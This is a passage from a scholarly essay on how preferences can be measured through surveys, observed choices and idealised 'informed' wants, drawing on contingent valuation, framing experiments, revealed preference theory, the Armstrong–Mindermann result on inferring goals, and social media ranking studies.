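| Total | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Settlement for natural resources | $1 billion | $8.8 billion |

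The totals exaggerate the difference between the two surveys. The Alaskan figure comparable to the Gulf survey's $153 is $53.60, or about $95 after adjusting for inflation. So households valued preventing the Gulf spill roughly one and a half times as much as preventing the Alaskan one. Their valuations were not proportional to the amount of oil spilled, but there is no obvious reason why they should be.

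### Answers that change with the question

In 1991 William Desvousges and colleagues asked about 1,200 shoppers in two malls in Georgia what they would pay for covers to keep migrating birds out of oily ponds. One group heard that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents per bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the last.

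Critics took this to show that people will pay for a good cause but hardly notice how much good their money would do. Carson (2012) offers a different explanation in *Contingent Valuation*. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population. An ecologist might well think these differences hardly mattered. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1 and 10 per cent of the population, people would pay noticeably more to protect the larger share. This is a good defence of the respondents, but it also means that their answers depended on which of two true descriptions they focused on.

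The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a stranger inconsistency in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They asked people to choose between pairs of bets and, separately, to put a price on each bet. A typical pair looked like this:

- Safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

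The safe bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the finding that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They suspected, among other things, that people were careless because nothing was at stake, so they paid some participants according to their answers. Among those participants, people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 70 per cent of the time. People who chose the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet only 13 per cent of the time, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The usual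 account is that people naming a price start from the dollar prize, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which could produce some preference reversals by chance. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Graham Loomes and Ganna Pogrebna allowed for this and still found that choosing and pricing gave systematically different results.

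A ministry could face the same problem when it asks villagers about malaria. They might choose a plan that will almost certainly prevent a few cases over one with a small chance of ending the disease, but say they would pay more for the second. A survey team that asked only which plan they would choose, or only how much they would pay for each, would not discover the inconsistency.

The best-known example of framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which gave two groups the same options in different words. Both groups had to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first group could save 200 for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain. The second group read the options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people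 would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They found the effect again, but it was about half as large as in the original study. There is also some doubt about what it shows. David Mandel suggested in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two groups are choosing between different things. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin disagreed in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). Whoever is right, a specifier should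 avoid the ambiguity, which is easily done by putting both the survivors and the deaths on the same card.

### Patients and the public

People's answers also depend on whether they have the condition they are scoring. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson collected examples in *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003). In one, members of the public scored life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients scored it at 0.56. In another, people without a colostomy scored life with one at 0.80, while people who had one scored it at 0.92.

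Using the patients' higher scores helps some patients and hurts others, though it may seem kinder. For example, a ministry might have to choose between keeping 100 dialysis patients alive for ten more years and sparing 100 other people ten years on dialysis.

| | Public's score (0.39) | Patients' score (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 patients alive for ten years | 390 | 560 |
| Spare 100 people ten years on dialysis | 610 | 440 |

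The figures are quality-adjusted life years. The ministry should prevent kidney disease if it uses the public's score, and keep the patients alive if it uses the patients' score. The better patients rate their lives, the less valuable a cure or a preventive programme appears.

Each group may be making a mistake. Healthy people tend to think about what an illness would take away and forget how much of their day would stay the same. They also underestimate how well they would adapt. Patients know what the illness is like, but they may have forgotten what good health is like, or lowered their standards to suit what they can still do. Experience alone doesn't settle the matter, because people who have lived with the same condition can rate it differently. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006) that former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than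 current patients did.

The size of the gap is also in dispute. Marjolein Dolders and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2006 and found no significant difference between patients and the public. Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout did the same in 2010 and found that patients gave higher scores.

NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, generally uses the public's scores. The main argument is that the public pays for the service and anyone may need it. That is a good reason to let the public decide how to divide the budget, but a weaker one for letting them judge what dialysis is like. A ministry could ask patients to describe a condition and then have the public score the description, which is roughly what NICE's method already does, but the public would still have to imagine whatever the description leaves out.

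### Whether there was an answer to find

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from results like these that people often have no stored ranking for an interviewer to find, and that they put one together when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. He and others compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who says that pitches aren't balls or strikes until he calls them. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, Kanwal and Tran accept this view and add that asking about a preference therefore helps to form it.

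Others argue that most of these failures come from bad questions. After the Alaskan spill, Exxon sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable, and the US government's ocean agency, NOAA, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. The panel reported in 1993 that a well-conducted survey could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. Under its strict rules, researchers should interview a random sample in person, describe the plan accurately, ask people to vote on it at a stated cost, check that they understood, and test whether they would pay more for a larger benefit.

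Jerry Hausman, an economist who had edited the volume of Exxon's research, was not persuaded. In 1994 he and Diamond argued in *Contingent Valuation* that surveys needed to pass an adding-up test. If a household would pay $20 to clean the north shore of a bay and, once that was done, another $15 to clean the south shore, it should pay $35 to clean both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. By 2012, in a second article called *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman thought the method was hopeless and that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". Besides the trouble with scope, he objected that people say they will pay more than they really would, and that they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Until researchers solved these problems, he wrote, their surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making". He preferred to rely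 on experts and the political process, which the OECD calls controversial.

Carson answers each objection, though he is hardly neutral either, having led the Alaskan study.

- **Scope.** In a review of earlier tests, he found 30 in which people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. In two large surveys they would pay almost twice as much.
- **Adding up.** To take the test, people have to imagine that they already have the first good and have already paid for it. Students also failed it when the goods were coffee and pizza.
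- **Overstatement.** People who are told that a question is purely hypothetical do say they would pay more, typically by about 35 per cent. Researchers therefore need to convince them that the survey may influence a real decision. Across 616 comparisons with estimates from actual behaviour, such as what people spend to reach a fishing site, survey estimates were on average 11 per cent lower.
- **Gains and losses.** The gap between what people will pay and what they will accept is about as large in real markets as it is in surveys.

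*From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), another reply to Hausman, makes the more modest claim that the debate is still open and that dismissing the method is unwarranted.

Carson's evidence on overstatement is weakest for things people never use, where surveys are most needed. The 616 comparisons concern things people do use, and no one's behaviour shows what they would pay for a Sound they will never visit. The closest substitute is a real ballot. In a few American cases, researchers ran a survey with almost the same wording as a ballot proposition, and the results were close. Carson's replies about pizza and markets could also support either side. If people are inconsistent about pizza too, then surveys are no worse than shopping, but Slovic would say that preferences for pizza are constructed as well.

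Researchers repeated the Alaskan survey nationally two years later and got almost the same result. That is reassuring about the sampling, but it doesn't settle the argument with Slovic, because the same 40-minute interview could lead people to construct the same answer twice. A better test would use different interviews that all described the spill fairly. If they produced similar results, it would matter much less whether people had the preference beforehand.

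Both sides are probably right, but about different questions. A mother who has lost a child to malaria knows that she wants the disease gone, however an interviewer phrases the question, but she may have no view on how much tax she would pay to preserve a mosquito species. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) that when people have no existing view, researchers should work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is there, and more like architects, who help people build a view they can defend. In practice this means presenting the trade-offs one at a time and sometimes letting people discuss the choice with others.

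### Checking the questions

A survey team can test for many of these faults before anyone acts on the results.

| Check | What to look for | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Support falls as the price rises | Alaska: 67% at $10, 34% at $120 |
| Scope | People pay more for more of what they want | Birds: $80, $78 and $88. Gulf: $136 and $153 |
| Adding up | The parts, bought in turn, cost as much as the whole | Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that passed |
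| Repetition | Similar people give similar answers later | Alaska: almost identical after two years |
| Wording | Equivalent descriptions get the same answer | Disease: 72% and 22% chose the certain option |
| Format | Choosing and pricing give the same order | Bets: 70% of choices for the safe bet were reversed |

In the Gulf study, about half the respondents heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, while the rest also heard about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The longer list raised the lowest estimate of the mean from $136 to $153. That gap alone, at about 1.8 standard errors, is not much bigger than chance could produce. But support for the plan was also higher with the longer list at all five tax amounts, and Bishop and colleagues report that formal tests confirmed the pattern. People did respond to the extra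 damage, but this comparison can't show whether $17 is enough for it.

A failed check does not always mean the survey was bad. Someone may like the idea of a few more wolves but not a great many, so she will pay less for the larger number. Before throwing out any answers, a team should ask people why they gave them.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a survey is accurate either. If everyone overstated what they would pay by half, support would still fall as the price rose, people would still offer more money for larger benefits, and the survey would produce the same wrong result every year. The checks catch answers that contradict each other, but detecting a consistent exaggeration requires comparing the answers with what people do.

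### More questions than anyone could answer

Even with perfect questions, there would be too many to ask. Konya and colleagues represent what people want as an enormous table called a Will matrix. Each row is a person, and each column is an item, such as a wish, a value or a plan for a city. Each cell records how well the item fits what that person wants. To estimate how well a possible future suits someone, one multiplies each cell in their row by how closely that future matches the item, then adds up the results.

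Suppose each of the world's eight billion people contributes one item, and anyone can judge an item in ten seconds. A person working nonstop for a year, without sleep, would judge about 3.2 million items, or 0.04 per cent of the total. Judging all of them would take about 2,500 years, more than 30 lifetimes.

Sampling makes this limit less important for many decisions. A ministry usually needs to know how opinion is divided, and a random sample of 1,000 people is enough for a fair estimate. If 1,000 people judged each item, every person on Earth would have to judge only 1,000 items, which would take less than three hours at ten seconds each. The assumption that a judgment takes ten seconds is a bigger problem. If each item took 40 minutes, as a single plan did for the Alaskan researchers, the same task would take each person about 17 working weeks. Samples also reveal little about what any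 particular person wants, which an assistant or a doctor needs to know.

People also have preferences about combinations of items. A villager may like both altered mosquitoes and a village veto, but those two answers don't show whether she would accept the mosquitoes without the veto. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million possible plans, so the usual solution is to ask about some combinations and estimate the rest, as Dolan did for health. Konya and colleagues point to software that predicts a person's missing answers from those of similar people, and to language models that can generate new items from old ones. Somebody still has to check the predictions against real answers, especially for people with unusual views.

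Nobody can ask people about everything, so someone has to choose the questions. Konya and colleagues would choose them based on how the answers will be used. A legislature passes a few lasting laws, so it should ask about shared problems on which people's views are fairly stable. An AI agent that could take millions of actions a minute would need answers on as wide a range of subjects as possible, including those people disagree about, so that it could tell what to avoid.

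Whoever writes the questions can also include only options that somebody has thought of. A villager asked in 1950 what she wanted done about malaria might have said drains, DDT or a clinic, but neither she nor the official asking her would have thought of a gene drive.

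## Inferring wants from behaviour

The ministry can also learn what villagers want by looking at what they buy and do. If a woman walks ten miles to fetch a bed net, she presumably wants it, whatever she told the survey team. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference.

### The consistency test

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what people buy without referring to what goes on in their minds. He relied on a condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone takes *X* when she could have had *Y*, she must never take *Y* when she could have had *X*.

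Suppose a villager spends $20 a year on nets and repellent. In the first year a net costs $4 and a bottle of repellent $2, and she buys four nets and two bottles. She could have bought two nets and four bottles for $16, so by Samuelson's reasoning she prefers what she bought. The next year the prices are swapped, and she buys two nets and four bottles, although her old purchase would now cost only $16. No fixed ranking fits both choices. She may have a good reason, such as still having last year's nets, but Samuelson's test assumes that nothing relevant has changed.

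If someone chose consistently from every possible set of options, all their choices would fit a complete and transitive ranking. Real purchases cover only a few of these sets, so economists usually apply a stronger axiom that also rules out longer cycles, such as *X* over *Y*, *Y* over *Z* and *Z* over *X*.

Passing the test proves less than it seems to. A shopper who always took whichever item came first in the alphabet would pass, and her revealed ranking would be alphabetical order. Someone who gets richer every year while prices stay the same would also pass easily. She could not have afforded her newer purchases in earlier years, so her choices cannot contradict each other.

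Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This view may be enough for predicting sales, but it isn't enough for a ministry that means to give people what they want. People also seem to have preferences about things they can't choose between, such as which lottery prize they win.

### Beliefs, menus and self-control

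A choice depends on what the chooser believes as well as on what she wants. Suppose a ministry sees only that a mother would pay at most $5 for a mosquito net. It can't tell from this how much she values avoiding malaria for her son. Avoiding the illness is worth $10 to her if she thinks the net lowers his chance of catching it this year by 50 percentage points, but $100 if she thinks the net lowers it by 5 points.

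Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that people's choices would fail to reveal their preferences even if we could take their beliefs as given.

One difficulty is that the available options can change what a choice means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. Another visitor stays for tea, but on his next visit he leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even though they know what they want. An observer can make the first guest's choices consistent by treating "the last piece of fruit" as a different option from "an apple". But any behaviour will look consistent if the options are described in enough detail,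 so the observer has to decide which differences the guest might care about.

Lapses of self-control cause a different problem. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If he still prefers one apple today to two tomorrow when day 50 arrives, he will abandon his plan and take the single apple. Similarly, a smoker may give his cigarettes to a friend at night and buy a new packet in the morning. He has given up cigarettes to avoid smoking and spent money to smoke, so his behaviour doesn't show which choice the ministry should help him with.

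### One choice, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is much more general. They wrote about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, *R*, scores what she does by how well it serves her goals. The planner, *p*, turns those goals into behaviour, and it includes all her false beliefs, biases and lapses of will. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. An explanation fits if

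*p*(*R*) = π

The first result is that for any behaviour π and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. This follows immediately, because a planner can produce π regardless of the goals it receives.

Suppose a villager can have a free mosquito net or a free bar of soap, and takes the soap. At least four explanations fit her choice. The one a neighbour would probably give is that she wants to avoid malaria and wrongly believes that it comes from dirt.

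| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid malaria | Picks what she thinks will work, but believes dirt causes malaria | A net |
| To take the soap, for its own sake | Picks what she wants most | Soap |
| To catch malaria | Picks what she thinks will work worst, and believes dirt causes malaria | More mosquitoes |
| Nothing | Takes the soap whatever her goals are | Nothing in particular |

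In the third explanation, her goal is the opposite of the one in the first, but she pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same. In symbols, if *p* and *R* fit her behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*.

We could explain to her how malaria spreads and offer the choice again. If she then takes the net, that fits the neighbour's explanation, but it also fits the other two. On the second, she wants, for its own sake, to take soap before the explanation and a net after it. On the third, she wants malaria but always picks what she thinks will work worst, and she now believes the net prevents it. Further experiments can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, since speaking is also behaviour, and someone who wanted malaria but always worked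 against her own goals would say that she wants to stay well.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to work out the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations come close to that minimum. "She wants nothing and does this" is the behaviour plus a short instruction, and the reversed explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added.

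They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since a full account of someone's biases contains a great many numbers. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its reverse. The result does depend on the programming language, but designing one that makes the right answer very short would require already knowing that answer.

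### Where the assumptions come from

Nobody seriously believes that the villager wants malaria. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about people, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. If we assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, at least in easy and familiar situations, we can already rule out the reversed explanation.

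AI researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, but with some random error. In the standard version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If buying cigarettes is worth 2 units more to a man than not buying them, he will buy them on about 88 per cent of mornings. A model that observes him buying them at that rate therefore infers a difference in value of 2. This method goes wrong when errors aren't random. The more often a craving leads the man to buy cigarettes despite his plan to stop, the higher the value the model will assign to smoking. Some researchers have therefore built models that estimate a person's impatience and preferences together, but someone must first specify what sort of impatience counts as a mistake.

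Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. An observer who could read her thinking as a computer program might find that she stayed in because she liked her chances given the cards, which suggests she wants the money, or because Bob's confidence convinced her that he would win, which suggests she wants to flatter him. This works only if the observer can tell which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain that way.

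People routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as sensible behaviour. That view varies between people, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

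The theorem matters little where everyone shares the assumption, but it matters more for the smoker. One official thinks he enjoys smoking and has weighed the risk, while another thinks he is addicted and wants to stop. Both explanations are sensible, and choosing between them requires judging which of his impulses represent him. An official who claims to infer the answer from sales figures alone has made that judgment without noticing.

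### What people click on and what they endorse

Social media companies infer wants from behaviour on a very large scale. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm scored posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people wanted the posts this algorithm chose for them.

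In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences between the engagement feed and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

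| | Engagement feed against newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Yet users rated its tweets only very slightly higher overall and its political tweets lower. These differences are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Still, a company that judged what people wanted by their time on the site would have misjudged the political tweets.

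Milli and colleagues also re-sorted about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. When asked what they want, people may choose tweets that flatter them, so this feed is not obviously better for them or for their politics.

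Some behaviour matches people's stated values much better than other behaviour does. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed and −0.15 for posts the ranking promoted. Likes and reposts also matched people's stated values. Replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting could explain the mismatch between the ranking and users' values, but they have not tested the cause, and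 their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the ranking slightly favoured Republicans' values.

A feed can also change what people want while measuring it, which is a matter for a later section.

### What markets register

Prices have a clear advantage over clicks because buyers give something up. But markets record only wants for things that someone can sell. A villager can buy mosquito repellent but not the survival of a mosquito species, and people not yet born can't buy anything. Economists can sometimes estimate the value of something unsold from related purchases, such as the value of clean air from the higher price of houses that have it. That doesn't help with the wishes of people who care about Prince William Sound but will never visit it.

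Markets also weight wants by the money behind them. Economists often estimate the value of safety from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If a worker in a rich country takes an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $500, the implied value of preventing one death is $5 million. If a much poorer worker takes the same risk for $5, the implied value is $50,000. The poorer worker may want to live just as much, but he accepts less because he needs the money more.

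People may not buy something they want even when its price is very low. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered bed nets to pregnant women at Kenyan clinics (*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, 2010). Raising the price from zero to 60 cents cut the share of women who took one by 60 percentage points. Women who got free nets were no less likely to use them than those who paid. A ministry that judged by sales would have concluded that most of the women didn't want nets.

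### When to trust behaviour over speech

Behaviour is usually better evidence of what people want than what they say when a choice is familiar and the person bears the consequences and soon learns what they are. A family that has bought repellent every month for years knows whether it works for them. Behaviour also helps when people have a reason to please an interviewer. A father may tell a health worker that his children sleep under a net because he knows she hopes they do, and she will learn more by checking whether nets hang over the beds.

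When people act on a false belief, can't afford what they want, or react before thinking, their words show what they want better than their actions do. The same is true when one person's choice makes no difference to the result, as when one household among thousands decides whether to drain a pond. If people's words and actions conflict, the ministry can show them what they have done and ask whether they would do it again. Some will make excuses, but others will mention a false belief or a shortage of money that the ministry can check.

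What people say and do is limited evidence of what they would want in circumstances they haven't experienced. Behaviour is the more limited of the two, because people can choose only among the options on offer. Suppose two neighbours have bought the same nets every year for twenty years, one because she hates being bitten and the other because she is afraid of malaria. Reducing the number of mosquitoes would suit them both. Replacing the mosquitoes with ones that bite but carry no malaria would give the second woman everything she wanted from her nets and the first almost nothing. Their purchases don't reveal this difference, because until now every way of avoiding malaria that they could buy also kept the insects off. The ministry would have to ask them, and they would be answering about a kind of mosquito they have never lived with.

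## Correcting preferences for ignorance and deprivation

Some villagers may oppose altered mosquitoes because they think a bite could change their children's genes. They would sincerely express that opposition in a survey, and they might buy extra repellent. Their answers and purchases would be consistent, but both would be based on a mistake about biology.

An informed preference is what someone would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Sometimes a specifier can find it just by talking to her. Konya and colleagues describe a person who wants no nuclear reactors because he believes they cause cancer and doesn't want people to die slow and painful deaths. His wish about reactors is instrumental to his terminal wish that people not die this way. If he learns that reactors cause very few cancers, and that coal plant smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity,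 he may come to favour reactors without changing his mind about painful deaths.

This correction doesn't overrule him, because he gave the belief as his reason, anyone can check whether it is true without deciding what he ought to want, and he can say afterwards whether he has changed his mind. Philosophers have tried to extend the idea to people who know too little to ask the right questions, and to choices between whole ways of life.

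### Procedures for finding an informed preference

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire these accounts. Mill thought that people who knew two pleasures well should judge which was better. Later writers replaced Mill's judges with an improved version of the person herself.

Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is the closest to something a person could actually do. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, and Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) describes what it involves.

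1. The person collects facts that the science of her day accepts or that public evidence supports, along with the principles of logic.
2. She picks out those that could strengthen or weaken some particular desire of hers.
3. She pictures each one vividly, again and again.
4. If a desire survives, it is rational, and if it fades, it isn't. Brandt defined the good as what it is rational to desire.

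During the procedure, nobody tells the person what she should want. Brandt expected it to weaken cravings that early deprivation had exaggerated, as when someone who went hungry as a child can't stop hoarding food.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton imagined an adviser who is the same person, but with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no errors in reasoning. Railton held that what is good for the actual person is what this adviser would want him to want. His example, from *Moral Realism* (1986), is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His adviser would want him to want clear liquids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person, rather than for himself, because a fully informed person has different needs from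 an ignorant one. Someone who already knows a city has no use for a map, but would want his ignorant self to buy one.

In the 1977 essay where he excluded malicious preferences, John Harsanyi said that a person's "true" preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted utilitarians to add up these preferences rather than the ones people show in their behaviour.

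*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a far more ambitious proposal for the first goal of a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what everyone would want if they were better informed and better people, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him.

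1. It adds knowledge, so Fred asks for box B.
2. It adds thinking time. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. It makes people more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the system doesn't count it as what Fred wants.
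4. It lets people grow up together, because they change each other's minds.
5. It looks for agreement. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.
6. It applies the result to the procedure itself, which people might want to rewrite or abandon.

Yudkowsky named three things that make such a prediction less trustworthy. Spread means a person could end up wanting any of several things. Muddle means her wants contradict each other, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. He thought these should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". If people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.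 Later in the essay, he made these rules optional because requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt.

Konya and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's procedure as a way of correcting errors about reality. That description fits the example of Fred and the diamond, but Fred's hatred isn't a factual error. To discount it, the system has to favor one part of Fred over another.

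### Why informed wants should count for more

The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that theorists who think wants make things good have no good reason to improve those wants first. People clean a watch so that it will show the right time. If the right time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to clean it. So anyone who improves a person's wants seems to assume that there is a right answer independent of those wants, which these theorists deny.

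Sobel replies that a want is a response to an option, and information gives a person a more accurate idea of what the option would be like. To find out which ice cream she likes best, she can rinse her mouth between flavours, taste them when equally hungry and vary the order. None of this requires a view about which flavour she ought to like. He adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

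Sobel's reply seems right, and it limits what a specifier may correct. It justifies telling villagers what a mosquito bite can and can't do, but doesn't by itself justify making them calmer, more patient or less hateful, which Harsanyi's state of mind and Yudkowsky's third step might do.

### No neutral way to present the facts

Velleman objects to Brandt that the same fact can affect a person's desires differently depending on how they represent it. A villager could learn how deadly malaria is from a statistic, a photograph of a feverish child or a neighbour who lost a son, and an instruction to represent the fact vividly doesn't specify which of these to use.

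Experience may not remove the effect. Geurts, in *Goodness*, describes experiments in which people rated ground beef more highly when it was labelled 75 per cent lean than when it was labelled 25 per cent fat. After they had tasted the beef, the difference was smaller but still there.

Some true and vivid thoughts also change desires for no good reason. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that dwelling on what goes on inside other people's bodies could put someone off eating with them. Few people would conclude that wanting to eat with friends was irrational.

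The philosopher Adrian Piper objects to the repetition as well. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper argues that wearing down a desire by exposure is conditioning, not reasoning, so Brandt's test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational. Brandt tried to keep the test realistic by calling a desire irrational only if the exposure would actually weaken it. Piper replies that "would actually" still describes something imaginary. This reply is less convincing for a fear of spiders, since the person can look at spiders for ten weeks and see whether the fear weakens. But nobody can test all her desires this way, and a definition of what is good for her has to cover every one.

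A specifier can reduce the problem by presenting the facts in several ways. If a mother wants malaria gone after seeing the number, the photograph and the neighbour, it doesn't matter which was neutral.

### Lives one has to live to know

Ice cream flavours are easy to compare because tasting one doesn't turn the taster into someone else. Lives are harder to compare, as when a young woman could farm in her village, enter a convent or sing in the capital. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an adviser could learn enough about such lives to rank them. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary by the writer Gwern, lays out the possibilities.

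If the adviser only reads about the convent, she may miss what a life of devotion is like from inside. If she lives each life in turn and remembers them all, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. After singing in the capital, she won't experience farming as a woman who has never left the village would. Her ranking could then depend on the order in which she lived the lives, and there are six possible orders for three lives and more than 3.6 million for ten.

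Amnesia could keep one life from affecting how the adviser experiences the next. She would forget each life before starting another and get all her memories back at the end. She would then remember the sincere verdicts she reached as a nun, a singer and a farmer, but it is unclear from whose point of view she should weigh them.

Gwern replies that the argument requires the adviser never to be wrong, a standard no one applies to other ways of judging. Among the defenders he describes, Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must take up a nun's point of view to assess a nun's life, because one can know what something is like without judging it. One of Gwern's readers suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for her. Someone specifying what people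 want can accept that answer, since incomplete rankings are common.

Connie Rosati asked why the young woman should listen to her adviser. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived a thousand lives may share very few of the young woman's concerns. Sobel suggested that the adviser might find her former self's life so impoverished that she would wish her former self dead.

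Rosati also complained that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that ideals are motives too. This answer lets the adviser take account of the young woman's ideals, but doesn't determine how much weight they should have when she is also tempted by something else.

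### The rational person inside

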